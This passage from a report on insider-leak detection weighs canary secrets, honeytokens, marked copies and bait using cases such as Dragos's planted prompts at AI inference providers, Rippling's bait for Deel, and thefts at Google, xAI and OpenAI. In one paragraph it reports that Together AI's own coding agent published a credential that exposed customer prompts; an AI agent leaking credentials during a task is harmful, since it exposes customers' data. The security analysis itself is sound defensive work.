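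Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so a model could not have memorised those keys and repeated them to another customer. Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying requests as they entered the provider's network. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) notes that this is Dragos's interpretation and that nobody has confirmed the cause.

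Dragos also believes that a single attacker had compromised two of the providers, because someone using one rented server tried secrets sent to both almost immediately after they were sent. A hidden supplier serving both providers might produce the same pattern. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes that prompts took and found systems it couldn't identify on several hundred of them.

The strongest outside support comes from Together AI, a provider that had little to gain from giving it. Its *Security event* (2026) notified customers that prompts from June and July had leaked. Faisal (2026) explains in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that an AI coding agent had published a credential for a private store of prompt samples. An intruder downloaded the samples, searched them for more credentials and tested the ones they found, five of which were Dragos's honeytokens.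 The canaries caught an outsider, but the initial mistake was made by a tool with authorised access, much like an insider who leaks by accident.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, lists two more providers that confirmed incidents. Phala said an attacker had taken over a server that lacked its full protections and could read requests sent through OpenRouter from 21 October to 8 November. Novita said a routing error had passed some requests to another company. *Dragos* did not name the three providers it found compromised, so these admissions support the study but do not confirm each of its findings.

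In response to the results, OpenRouter removed three providers, also unnamed, and withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer models, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the researchers had flagged only some of these endpoints, and that OpenRouter included the rest as a precaution. OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's method to run such checks continuously.

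#### People with authorised access

The thieves in the three breaches appear to have been outsiders. Dragos also caught people who handled the prompts as part of a service, which makes them closer to insiders. On one marketplace, sellers offered models at the lowest prices, switched on request logging and read what customers sent. Someone using a Mac on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in by hand. The same machine later tested several of the AWS keys. One of those keys had reached the marketplace through a gateway that forwarded traffic there without notifying its customers.

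A program belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos did not name, opened the planted links in more than half of the prompts sent to the laboratory's models between July and October. It opened the links in about two-thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or Zero Data Retention. Opening a link is weaker evidence of theft than using a key, but another program later tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, and only those in prompts sent to that laboratory's models.

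In another case, someone posted a planted link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace application, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt containing it. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. The people who opened it may have been employees investigating Dragos's complaint. But Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, so the full link must have come from a copy of the prompt that the company had kept.

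This part of the study is the most relevant to leaks of safety details. A developer could put a different link in each recipient's copy of a confidential evaluation, and if someone clicked a link, an alert would show whose copy it came from. But a reporter who received the evaluation might never click the link.

The AWS keys would be even less useful against such a leak. They caught thieves who were looking for credentials, whereas someone who reads a safety report for its conclusions has no reason to try a password in an appendix. The study's count of three breaches is therefore a minimum, since an attacker who copied prompts to learn companies' plans and ignored the keys could have gone unnoticed.

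### Alerts in ordinary companies

Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, caught an intruder with a canary credential in April 2025. The company said the attacker exploited a flaw in an automated process on GitHub, a site for storing and developing code, and copied the credentials available to that process. One of them was the canary, and its use alerted the security team. The company disabled the process and replaced its credentials. It said it had found no sign that the attacker had reached customer data or the systems that serve customers.

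The Grafana alert is good evidence that honeytokens work against an outsider who collects credentials and tests them. It is much weaker evidence that they work against employees, because an engineer at the company could learn what the real credentials are for and would have no need to try every one.

An outsider can also enter through an employee's account. Tracebit's *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials* says that canary AWS keys revealed the breach at CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software. CircleCI's report, published in January 2023, says that a customer alerted the company to suspicious activity on GitHub. The attacker had infected an engineer's laptop and stolen the engineer's logged-in session. Both accounts can be true if different customers noticed different signs, but Tracebit sells canaries and has an interest in crediting them.

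Tracebit also makes one of the few claims about employees. Its *How do I detect an insider threat?* reports that Zepz, a payments group, detected "real insider-risk activity" within weeks of installing Tracebit's product, after every other security tool had missed it. Tracebit doesn't say what the employee did, whether anything left the company or how many other alerts the canaries raised. "Insider risk" can include carelessness, so this might not have been a leak.

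The same page describes an innocent trigger at another customer. An engineer used a planted secret while searching for credentials, because the company had no proper process for someone in that role to get them. The security team responded with training. The alert was useful, since the engineer's workaround could have caused a serious error in a live system, but a company counting only leakers would record it as a false alarm. Tracebit, which sells canaries, acknowledges that malice "is not the usual finding" when employees touch them, but gives no percentage.

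In 2024, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre announced that it aimed to gather data on two million planted tokens and large numbers of decoy computers and services. In December 2025, it published early findings from ten trials with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers. The Centre saw a case for wider use of decoys, but found that organisations lacked impartial advice and good ways to measure results, and that badly configured decoys could create noise or new weaknesses.

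These findings mostly cover how to buy and run decoys. They do not include a detection rate for employees or a count of innocent staff who set off alarms. The trials could eventually produce both if participants record what kind of person caused each alert and which intrusions their canaries missed.

### Rippling's bait for Deel

Rippling and Deel sell competing software for managing staff. On 17 March 2025, Rippling sued Deel in federal court in California, alleging that it had recruited a spy in Rippling's Dublin office. The case is one of the best-documented public examples of a company using bait to test its suspicion of an employee.

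Rippling already had evidence from its logs. In Rippling's *Lawsuit Alleges $12 Billion "Unicorn" Deel Cultivated Spy, Orchestrated Long-Running Trade-Secret Theft* (2025), the company says that the employee searched its Slack, a workplace messaging system, more than 6,000 times in about four months, or roughly 50 times a day. The employee searched for "Deel" about 23 times a day on average and opened sales channels unrelated to the job. Rippling also had reason to suspect a mole because information had leaked, including employees' personal details that Deel had allegedly used to recruit them.

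These records pointed to one person, but they did not show where the information was going. To find out, Rippling created an empty Slack channel called "d-defectors". It then wrote a letter implying that the channel contained messages of interest to Deel, and sent it to only three people: Philippe Bouaziz, Deel's chairman, finance chief and general counsel; Deel's head of US legal affairs; and a lawyer at an outside firm. Within hours, the suspected employee searched for the channel for the first time.

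A company using targeted bait usually gives false information to the suspect and has to watch an outsider for a reaction. Rippling did the reverse by giving the bait to the suspected receivers and watching the employee through its own logs. The logs recorded the exact search and its time, so Rippling didn't have to interpret a rival company's behaviour.

The employee might have searched for the channel innocently, after noticing its odd name in a list or hearing about it from someone who helped prepare the trap. Either seems unlikely so soon after the letter, particularly for a channel nobody had used. More importantly, the search could not show which of the three recipients had passed on the name, or whether that person knew about a spy. Rippling claimed that the bait proved the involvement of Deel's "top executives or its legal representatives", but a recipient could have mentioned the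 letter to a colleague who then contacted the employee.

#### The employee's account

The employee, Keith O'Brien, later supplied some of the missing evidence in an affidavit to the Irish High Court. O'Brien said that Alex Bouaziz, Deel's chief executive and the chairman's son, had suggested that O'Brien stay at Rippling as a spy and had mentioned James Bond. O'Brien also described receiving $6,000 in November and further payments each month (Morse, 2025, *The alleged Deel spy just admitted to passing along company secrets*).

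HR Dive reports that, according to O'Brien's affidavit, Alex Bouaziz also gave the instruction to search for the channel, then withdrew it a few minutes later in case it was a trap. O'Brien had already searched. If that account is right, the letter had gone at least one step beyond its three recipients, because Bouaziz was not one of them. The bait would also have failed if he had hesitated for a few minutes before giving the instruction.

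O'Brien's evidence also has weaknesses. When court-appointed solicitors came for his phone, O'Brien locked himself in a bathroom. He afterwards admitted wiping the phone and later destroying it. The affidavit says Deel's lawyers advised destroying it and that Deel offered to pay for his family to stay in Dubai. The Irish judge said the destruction had damaged the litigation but imposed no punishment, since O'Brien had begun to comply with the court's orders. By then O'Brien was cooperating with Rippling's lawyers, so he had reasons to give an account that helped Rippling.

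Deel denies the allegations and said in April 2025 that it would debunk Rippling's and O'Brien's claims in court. In September 2026, a judge refused Deel's request to bar a key witness and sent its main counterclaims against Rippling to arbitration, as Stan (2026) reports from Bloomberg in *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case*. Those rulings did not decide whether Rippling's allegations were true.

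For AI developers, the case shows how a bait can add to evidence a company already has. Rippling had identified the employee from its logs before it wrote the letter. The bait connected that employee with Deel, which counting Slack searches could not do.

A developer that suspected a researcher of passing methods to a rival could copy the arrangement by mentioning a non-existent project to a few people at the rival. The arrangement would work less well for a leak to the press. A reporter who heard about a folder of suppressed safety results would probably ask several employees about it, and some of them might search for it out of worry. Their searches would show only that they had heard the reporter's question, and the company would have started a false rumour about its own safety record.

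### Mistral's watermarked model

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An anonymous user advertised it the same day on the message board 4chan. VentureBeat reported that people who tried the model noticed that it performed unusually well and expected prompts in the same format as models from Mistral, a French AI company. Some guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

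Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was an old Mistral model and wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version. Because the customer had authorised access, this was an insider leak of model weights.

Neither Mensch in his statement nor reporters in their accounts said that the watermark identified anyone. Mistral might have given every customer the same watermark. Even if each customer had a different one, the company could have traced the leak another way, for example by asking its few early customers or receiving a confession. Mistral also could not have learned from a customer's watermark that an individual employee was responsible.

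The watermark evidently didn't alert Mistral to the leak before the model was public. Users had already spotted the resemblance from the prompt format and the quality of the answers. The watermark also didn't help the company recover the weights. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Mistral appeared to have no plans to have the model removed. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution".

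Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because the model was old and the company was known for releasing models openly. A developer that lost its newest weights would have much more reason to investigate, and perhaps also to keep quiet if it identified the leaker, so that other recipients did not learn how the watermark worked. The Miqu case therefore confirms only that Mistral used a watermark and that it did not prevent the leak. We can't tell from it whether watermarks identify leakers in practice.

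### Tesla's marked emails

Elon Musk has given a much clearer account of a mark identifying a person, though with little supporting evidence. In October 2022, he answered a question on Twitter about how Tesla had found an employee who leaked information in 2008. He wrote that the company had sent everyone what looked like the same email, but each copy had a different pattern of single and double spaces between sentences. He said the pattern identified the leaker, whom Tesla then asked to leave.

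The method is plausible. Eight gaps between sentences allow 256 patterns, enough for a small company. But web browsers normally display two spaces as one, so the pattern would disappear from a leaked email published as ordinary text on a website. Tesla would have needed the original message, an image of it, or a copy of the web page's source code that still contained the extra spaces. In his short account, Musk did not say which of these Tesla had.

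Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography of Musk gives a different account of a leak from the same period, in which an employee wrote to the gossip site Valleywag about Tesla's shortage of cash. According to Vance, Musk pasted the published letter into a document, checked the file size and looked in the printer logs for a document of the same size. The employee who had printed it apologised and resigned. Musk and Vance may be describing two different leaks, or one of them may have the method wrong. If the printer story is correct for the leak Musk had in mind, he identified the employee through ordinary logs rather than the marked emails.

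Valleywag also reported a failure. By its account, Musk sent employees slightly different versions of an email in 2009 to find out who was leaking, but Tesla's general counsel unknowingly undermined the test by forwarding one version to the staff. Any leak of that version would have been traced to the general counsel, so a leaker could have escaped detection without understanding how the emails were marked.

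An AI developer that wants to use marked copies has to stop staff from forwarding them, and do so without explaining why. Otherwise, it has to accept that a mark may identify someone who only forwarded their copy to help a colleague, rather than the person who leaked it.

### Open decoys and aimed baits

The cases vary in what the organisation knew before the canary produced its evidence, and in who has told the story since.

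| Canary | Who set it off or left the trace | Did the organisation already suspect someone? | Who gave the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragos's false secrets | Outside attackers, resellers and an AI laboratory's program | No | A security company, with some confirmation from providers |
| Grafana's honeytoken | An outside attacker | No | The company that planted it |
| Planted secret at a Tracebit customer | An engineer with no intent to leak | No | A company that sells canaries |
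| Rippling's empty channel | An employee, who later admitted spying | Yes, one employee | The company suing its rival, and the employee |
| Mistral's watermark | Unknown whether it identified anyone | Unknown | Mistral's chief executive |
| Tesla's spacing | An employee | It knew of a leak, but apparently not the source | Tesla's chief executive, 14 years later |

Rippling had a large advantage over a company that leaves a decoy open to all its staff, because it was testing someone already under suspicion. Suppose it had thought there was a 50% chance that the employee was working for Deel, and that a spy had a 50% chance of taking the bait and an innocent employee one chance in 1,000. A search for the channel would then raise the probability of spying to 99.8%. If leakers and innocent staff took the bait at those same rates when a decoy was open to 5,000 people, five of them leakers, only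 about a third of those who touched it would be leakers, because leakers make up so little of the staff.

The first calculation depends on how accurately the investigator estimated the probability of guilt beforehand. An investigator who dislikes an employee, or who has misread the logs, may say 50% when 10% would be fairer. A suspect who uses the company's search tool constantly is also more likely than other staff to find the bait by accident. With a starting probability of 10% and a one-in-20 chance of an innocent search, the result falls to about 53%. The log entry is the same as in the first calculation, but a company would be badly mistaken to treat it as proof.

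An aimed bait can also test only the suspicion its designers had. If Rippling had suspected the wrong employee, it might have watched only that person's searches and missed the spy's. Watching everyone's searches for the channel name would have avoided this with little extra effort, because the bait did not have to change. A decoy open to all staff needs no initial suspicion, so it can give a company its first warning of a leak.

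A failed bait should reduce suspicion only a little. Under the assumptions that gave 99.8%, an employee who did not search for the channel would still have a 33% chance of being a spy, down from 50%. A security team that expects the bait to succeed might keep trying new ones. Each attempt gives an innocent person another chance to make a mistake that looks suspicious, and staff who discover the repeated attempts may reasonably feel that the company is trying to catch them out.

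### Which cases become public

Published accounts of successful canaries are a poor sample for estimating how often canaries work, because successes make good stories and the people who tell them often benefit. Rippling published its account on the day it sued a competitor. Tracebit describes its customers' alerts on pages that advertise its product. The full title of Moore's post ends with the advice that an AI supply chain "needs canaries". These interests don't make the accounts false, and Together AI's admission shows that outside evidence can support them.

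Failures of canaries and baits usually go unpublished. If an employee copies a report without touching the decoy beside it, the company gets no alert and may never learn of the copy. If it does find out, it has reason to keep quiet about a defence that didn't work. The Valleywag story is unusual because the trap failed in front of the whole staff and somebody told a reporter.

Companies have different reasons for not reporting innocent triggers. Most of these incidents are dull, and describing them could embarrass an employee or reveal where the decoys are. Investigators may also resolve an alert in a short conversation and keep no proper record of it. Tracebit recommends planning for such conversations and considers them a small burden. They may be harder on the employee, who may have learned that the company planted a trap and wants an explanation.

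Many successes remain secret too. In the British trials, 90% of participants said they would not publicly announce that they used deception. A developer that caught a spy with a false checkpoint would have little reason to describe it while still using others. The published cases may therefore leave out many catches and still overstate the share of leakers that canaries catch.

Counting published stories doesn't show how often canaries catch leakers. Suppose 1,000 companies each have one leaker, their canaries catch 5% of them, and half of the companies that catch someone publish the story. Readers would see 25 successes. They would also see 25 if only 100 companies used canaries and caught 50% of their leakers, a detection rate ten times higher.

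Dragos provides more of the missing information than most, because it published how many prompts it had planted and over what period. For the late October periods at one provider, it could even say that the attackers had taken every request. Nobody has a comparable figure for employees. To produce one, a developer would have to record every alert and its cause, how many staff could have reached each canary, and every leak it discovered another way. Those leaks would include the case of the contractors who used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, which the company learned about from an outside tip. That case would count as a miss if Anthropic had planted canaries within the contractors' reach, and as a gap in coverage if it had not.

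## Case reports: thefts and leaks at AI developers

Court records and press reports describe several thefts and leaks at AI developers that were discovered without any known help from a canary. Any judgment below about whether a canary would have exposed the insider sooner is an inference from the public facts.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said the thefts began three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. Ding took information about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, including chip designs. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that he took more than 2,000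 pages between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account.

Ding's job gave him authorised access to confidential material of this kind. According to the March 2024 indictment, he copied text from Google's files into the Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them from Google's own network. Because the files that left the company were new documents, a system checking for copies of the originals could easily miss them.

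According to the indictment, Google did not notice Ding's uploads for about 19 months. In early December 2023, it detected that he had uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. Ding told a company investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned later that month. A few days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own AI company. Google then cut off his access, searched its older network records and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

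Google also found camera footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge at the door of a Google building while Ding was in China, so the badge records alone would have suggested that he was in California.

A decoy would probably have exposed Ding much sooner. According to the indictment, he stole more than 500 files. If 1% of the files within his reach had been decoys and he had chosen at random, he would have had an even chance of opening one within the first 70 files, and a 99% chance by the 500th. With decoys at 0.1%, the chance by the 500th file would have been about 39%. Copying text into Notes would not have avoided the alarm, since he had to open a decoy to copy from it. These figures are too high if he mostly took documents he already knew from his work.

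However, the alarm might not have stopped Ding. When Google questioned him about an upload, he had an innocent explanation, and the company left his access in place for another three weeks. Opening one odd file in a folder of chip designs would be even easier to explain. The alarm would have helped most if it had prompted Google to search its network records in 2022, since those records showed the uploads.

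Marked copies would have been less useful. Hidden characters might have survived the pasting, as they did in the tests by Raz and colleagues, but Google could not read them while the documents sat in a private account. A mark could have triggered an alarm during upload only if Google had inspected the encrypted contents.

#### The verdict and the sentence

After three hours of deliberation, a jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the trade-secret convictions stand. The espionage charges required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and Chhabria found the evidence insufficient. He called the theft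 "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today (2026) reports a fine of $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

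A canary would probably not have changed the outcome on the espionage counts. Prosecutors had evidence that Ding founded a company in China, planned to reproduce Google's computing platform there and applied to a government talent programme, but the judge found that this did not establish whom he meant to benefit. A log entry for a decoy would have added evidence of the copying, which the jury had already accepted.

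### Xuechen Li at xAI

Xuechen Li's alleged theft was much quicker. He joined xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2024 as one of its first engineers. According to TechNadu's *Elon Musk's xAI Files Lawsuit Against Former Engineer*, xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 Li completed a sale of about $7 million in xAI shares and copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage, then resigned three days later to join OpenAI.

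xAI sued on 28 August, 34 days after the copying. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Li of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, unlawfully accessing computer data and fraud. xAI says that Li, once confronted, admitted in writing that he had taken secrets and tried to cover his tracks, with a criminal lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). These are a plaintiff's claims, although a written admission would be unusually strong evidence.

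The company must have had some evidence before it confronted Li. It specified the day, the laptop and the kind of destination in its allegation, which suggests that it relied on records from the laptop.

A decoy could have alerted xAI a few weeks earlier at most, because all the alleged copying took place on one day. Those weeks might have mattered, since an alert on 25 July would have reached the security team while Li was still an employee, and the company could have demanded the files back before he had time to share or hide them. But as one of the first engineers at a young company, Li would have known much of its material well, so a decoy would probably have caught him only if he copied whole folders.

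Ordinary backups would also have set off the decoys, so xAI could have given more weight to an alert from someone who had just sold a large block of shares. That would raise the proportion of people it investigated who were actually stealing files, but employees sell shares for many reasons, and Li had not yet resigned when he copied the files.

xAI had more trouble with the question of who else was involved. It brought a separate suit against OpenAI, which Judge Rita Lin dismissed in February 2026 because xAI had shown no misconduct by OpenAI and had merely pointed to eight employees who had moved there at around the same time. xAI amended its complaint and lost again. As Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports, Lin wrote that asking a candidate about past projects was a routine part of hiring.

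A canary could have supplied some evidence on this point. If the copied folder had contained a document with a beacon, and someone had opened it on OpenAI's network, xAI would have known that the file had reached the company. But the signal could have come from Li opening his own copy there. To show that OpenAI wanted the material, xAI would have needed something closer to Rippling's bait, which Rippling sent first to the suspected receivers.

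### Meta's LLaMA weights

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. It offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially, so nobody had to steal them from a server to leak them. About a week later, an anonymous user posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download all four models. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page for the project, on the pretext of saving Meta bandwidth.

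The person who first shared the files was probably an approved researcher or someone who got them from one. Meta has not publicly named a culprit. It sent takedown notices to some of the sites that hosted the weights or tools for downloading them, but copies had already spread too widely to recall.

A model fingerprint could have helped identify whose copy was leaked. Meta sent each approved applicant a personal download link, so it had a record of who had requested a copy and could have marked each copy when providing it. A decoy would not have exposed this leak, because the recipients were authorized to download the files. A canary could not have given much warning either, because the leaker revealed the leak by publishing the files.

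Meta does not appear to have altered the weights for each recipient. Users compared the checksums of the leaked and official files, and they matched. They would have differed if each recipient had received altered weights. A mark would have had a good chance of surviving, because the leaker shared the original files without fine-tuning, merging or quantising them.

Different checksums would have caused problems, however. Researchers use checksums to confirm that a download is complete and that two laboratories are studying the same model. Two recipients who compared theirs would soon have discovered the marking, and one who planned to leak could then have tried to remove it. Meta could have published a separate checksum for each download and announced that the copies were marked. That might have deterred some recipients from leaking without requiring any deception.

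A university group may keep one set of weights on a server that 30 students can read, so a fingerprint might have identified only an institution, as with Miqu, the Mistral model leaked the following year.

### A recorder in an OpenAI conference room

The next case involves speech, which leaves no trace in a file system. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) names the suspect as Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company since July 2025, and says that OpenAI dated the installation to about 28 September. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

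Authorities arrested Alfozan on 9 October. He faces one count under the federal Wiretap Act and has not been convicted. The charge covers attempts to intercept speech, so prosecutors do not have to show that he took anything. Nobody has publicly established that the device recorded a conversation. Gioino (2026) reports in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* that OpenAI copied the memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of its files.

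OpenAI says that its models traced the device to Alfozan. The evidence in the FBI's affidavit, as Gioino describes it, comes from cameras and logs:

- About six weeks before the installation, Alfozan allegedly asked an internal AI agent which meeting rooms held six or more people and where external partners usually met.
- Cameras recorded him near the room on ten different days in September, although only executives and their assistants could reserve it. There was no camera inside the room at the time.
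- In late September, an account on an AI chatbot linked to his wife asked for help with building a continuous audio recorder with an encrypted memory card. The complaint does not charge her.
- By 5 October, investigators had a camera in the room, and it filmed him checking behind the television.
- On the same day, security staff searched a bag that he had left in a printer room and found a second recording board of the same make.

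The first two items would be weak evidence on their own, because new employees ask where meetings take place and many people walk past the same room every day. If OpenAI had raised an alarm whenever someone asked about meeting rooms, it would mostly have flagged people organising meetings. The company has not said whether anyone noticed the questions to its agent before staff found the device.

The camera was much more informative, because few people have a reason to look behind a television. Suppose that 100 people were equally likely to have hidden the device, that the culprit had a 50% chance of returning to it while the camera was running, and that each innocent person had a one-in-1,000 chance of looking there in that time. A person filmed behind the television would then have about an 83% chance of being the culprit. This method resembles a targeted bait, except that investigators did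 not have to invent anything, because the device was already something that only the person who hid it was likely to look for.

A caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) describes the footage as showing Alfozan planting the device on 5 October, but according to the official account, staff had found the device five days earlier. This matters to the defence because a person may look behind a television without having hidden anything there.

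A canary would probably not have exposed the recorder sooner. Staff found it about two days after its installation, and decoy files don't reveal microphones. OpenAI could in principle have added a decoy to its internal agent, such as a false listing for an executive meeting room with a camera inside, but employees who were lost or looking for a free room would have entered the room too.

Bait might have been more useful after the discovery. If OpenAI had put the device back and staged a conversation in the room about a made-up product, it could have watched for the product's name in searches, in messages or at a rival. That might have shown who received the recordings, which is still in dispute. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond at the bail hearing on 24 November, citing insufficient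 evidence that he had spied for the Saudi government. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that his lawyer's motion said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was incomplete, and in early December they were seeking to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia.

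A staged conversation would have taken time, though, and Alfozan might have fled. According to the FBI, he and his family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia.

### OpenAI's search for press sources

OpenAI also uses AI to look for employees who talk to reporters. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises a February 2026 report by The Information, which relied on a person familiar with the matter. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The system finds files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. Nobody has reported whether it has caught anyone, though OpenAI dismissed employees over alleged leaks in 2024 and 2026.

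Unlike a canary, the system does not require the company to plant anything. Each document is the same for every reader, so the system can distinguish between people only by which documents they were allowed to open.

This approach has advantages over marking. A language model can match a fact in an article with the same fact in a memo even if the reporter has reworded it, whereas paraphrasing destroyed every text mark that Raz and colleagues tested. The company also doesn't have to put false figures in a safety report, and it can investigate leaks of unmarked documents.

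The system, however, produces a list of people with access. Suppose an article contains two unpublished facts, one that appears in a safety evaluation that 200 people can read and another that appears in a Slack channel with 60 members. If 15 people had access to both, the system might list those 15. If one of them is certainly the source and nothing else separates them, each has about a 7% chance of being the source. If there is only a 40% chance that the source is on the list, each person's chance falls below 3%.

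The source may be missing from the list for several ordinary reasons:

- The reporter may have had two sources, each of whom knew one of the facts. Neither would then need to have access to both.
- Someone may have heard the information at lunch or in a meeting.
- An investor, a contractor or an outside evaluator may have received it by a route that the company's access records do not cover.
- The system may have found the wrong document, for example a later summary of a discussion that began elsewhere.

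Being on the list is also weak evidence that a person knew the information. Many employees belong to channels that they never read.

Repeated leaks help identify a leaker only to a point. If the same person is behind five articles, that person should appear on most of the five lists, and employees with narrow access should drop out. But managers, system administrators and safety staff who review many projects will appear on nearly all of them, even if they have never spoken to a reporter. Ranking suspects by how many lists they are on would therefore partly rank them by how much access their jobs require.

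The search of emails and messages could produce better evidence, such as a message to the reporter. But an employee who knows that the company reads Slack would probably use a private phone, so finding no such message does little to clear anyone on the list.

A company could combine the two methods. If it had a list of 15 people, it could send each of them a differently marked copy of the next sensitive memo. Using two possible wordings in each of four places would give 16 versions, enough for everyone on the list to get a unique copy. The company might learn nothing if the source was someone not on the list.

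Access restrictions can also shorten the list of suspects after a leak. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun to confine sensitive projects to approved staff and to block outgoing internet connections by default. If only eight people may discuss a project, investigators can start with a short list even if no documents were marked, but all eight will be under suspicion whenever something about the project appears in the press.

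### What developers disclose about deception

AI developers disclose very little about their own canaries. The best-known public guide to protecting weights, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (May 2024), describes 38 ways to attack a developer, including bribing or coercing employees, and defines five security levels. A developer at the third level should be able to withstand criminal groups and insiders, while the fourth and fifth levels concern operations by the most capable states.

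The priorities in the report's summary are mostly preventive. RAND advises developers to keep the weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access, harden the interfaces through which people use a model, and hire outside teams to attack their defences. It also recommends insider-threat programmes and confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights while they are in use. Decoys are not among these priorities. A developer could include them in an insider-threat programme, but would need other sources for advice on how many to plant and how to handle false alarms.

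This emphasis on prevention suits weights better than safety details, which an employee can disclose without moving a file.

Anthropic has disclosed the most. It has confirmed that it uses honeypots, but it has not published how many it has, how often they raise alarms, how many of those alarms its own staff trigger, or whether a honeypot has ever caught anyone.

The safety frameworks that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI published in 2025 disclose even less. Google DeepMind's framework refers to RAND's security levels, which indicate how strong an attacker it expects to face but not whether it uses traps. In August 2025, the month it sued Li, xAI stated that its security was enough to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical model information. None of the four frameworks reports using decoys, marked copies or baits, and no developer has publicly described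 marking its safety reports to trace a leak.

The companies may still have secret canaries. But a developer could publish how many alarms it had in a year, and what share of them innocent staff set off, without revealing where any canary is. Without those figures, neither employees nor outsiders can judge whether alarms at an AI company are usually right.

### What exposed each case

The four cases came to light in different ways, and the last column is again an inference.

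| What exposed it | Case | Time before discovery | Would a canary probably have exposed it sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detected upload, then a public appearance that led Google to search its older records | Ding | About 19 months | Yes, a decoy among the technical files |
| Probably records from a work laptop | Li | Less than five weeks | Perhaps, by up to a few weeks |
| The leaker's own publication | LLaMA | About a week after release | No, but a fingerprint might have identified the recipient |
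| Staff who found the device, then cameras and logs | The OpenAI recorder | About two days | No |

Ding's case is the only one in which a canary could have led to much earlier detection. He used ordinary employee access to collect a large number of documents over many months, which is the behaviour that decoys detect best. In the other cases, Li allegedly copied files once and left, the LLaMA leaker received a copy legitimately, and whoever hid the recorder wanted conversations.

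These cases are a skewed sample, as are the published successes of canaries. Prosecutors and companies go to court when they have documents, devices or confessions, and the LLaMA leak became known because anyone could download the model. An employee who described a safety finding to a reporter over the phone would not appear in such a table.

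## Espionage cases: how spies were found and who was wrongly suspected

Companies seldom describe the employees they wrongly suspected. The American government did so after its worst espionage cases, because official reviewers could read the full search files, including the false leads. Their reports and the court records cover three well-known insiders. Investigators did not identify any of them with bait.

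### Aldrich Ames

In 1985 Aldrich Ames headed the CIA branch that checked the agency's Soviet operations for signs of betrayal. *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1994) recounts that on 13 June he gave the KGB documents identifying more than ten of the best Soviet sources of the CIA and the FBI. He had carried the papers out of headquarters in plastic bags. Soviet authorities began arresting the sources, and by the end of the year the CIA's Soviet division knew it had a serious leak. The FBI did not arrest Ames until February 1994.

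A list of people with access was not enough to identify Aldrich Ames. In 1991, a joint CIA and FBI unit found 198 CIA employees who had known about the betrayed cases and picked 29 to examine more closely. Members of the unit admitted that they made this selection more by judgment than by a scientific method, and those from the CIA relied partly on "vibes" about colleagues they knew. Every member's list of suspects included Ames, but some members suspected other people more.

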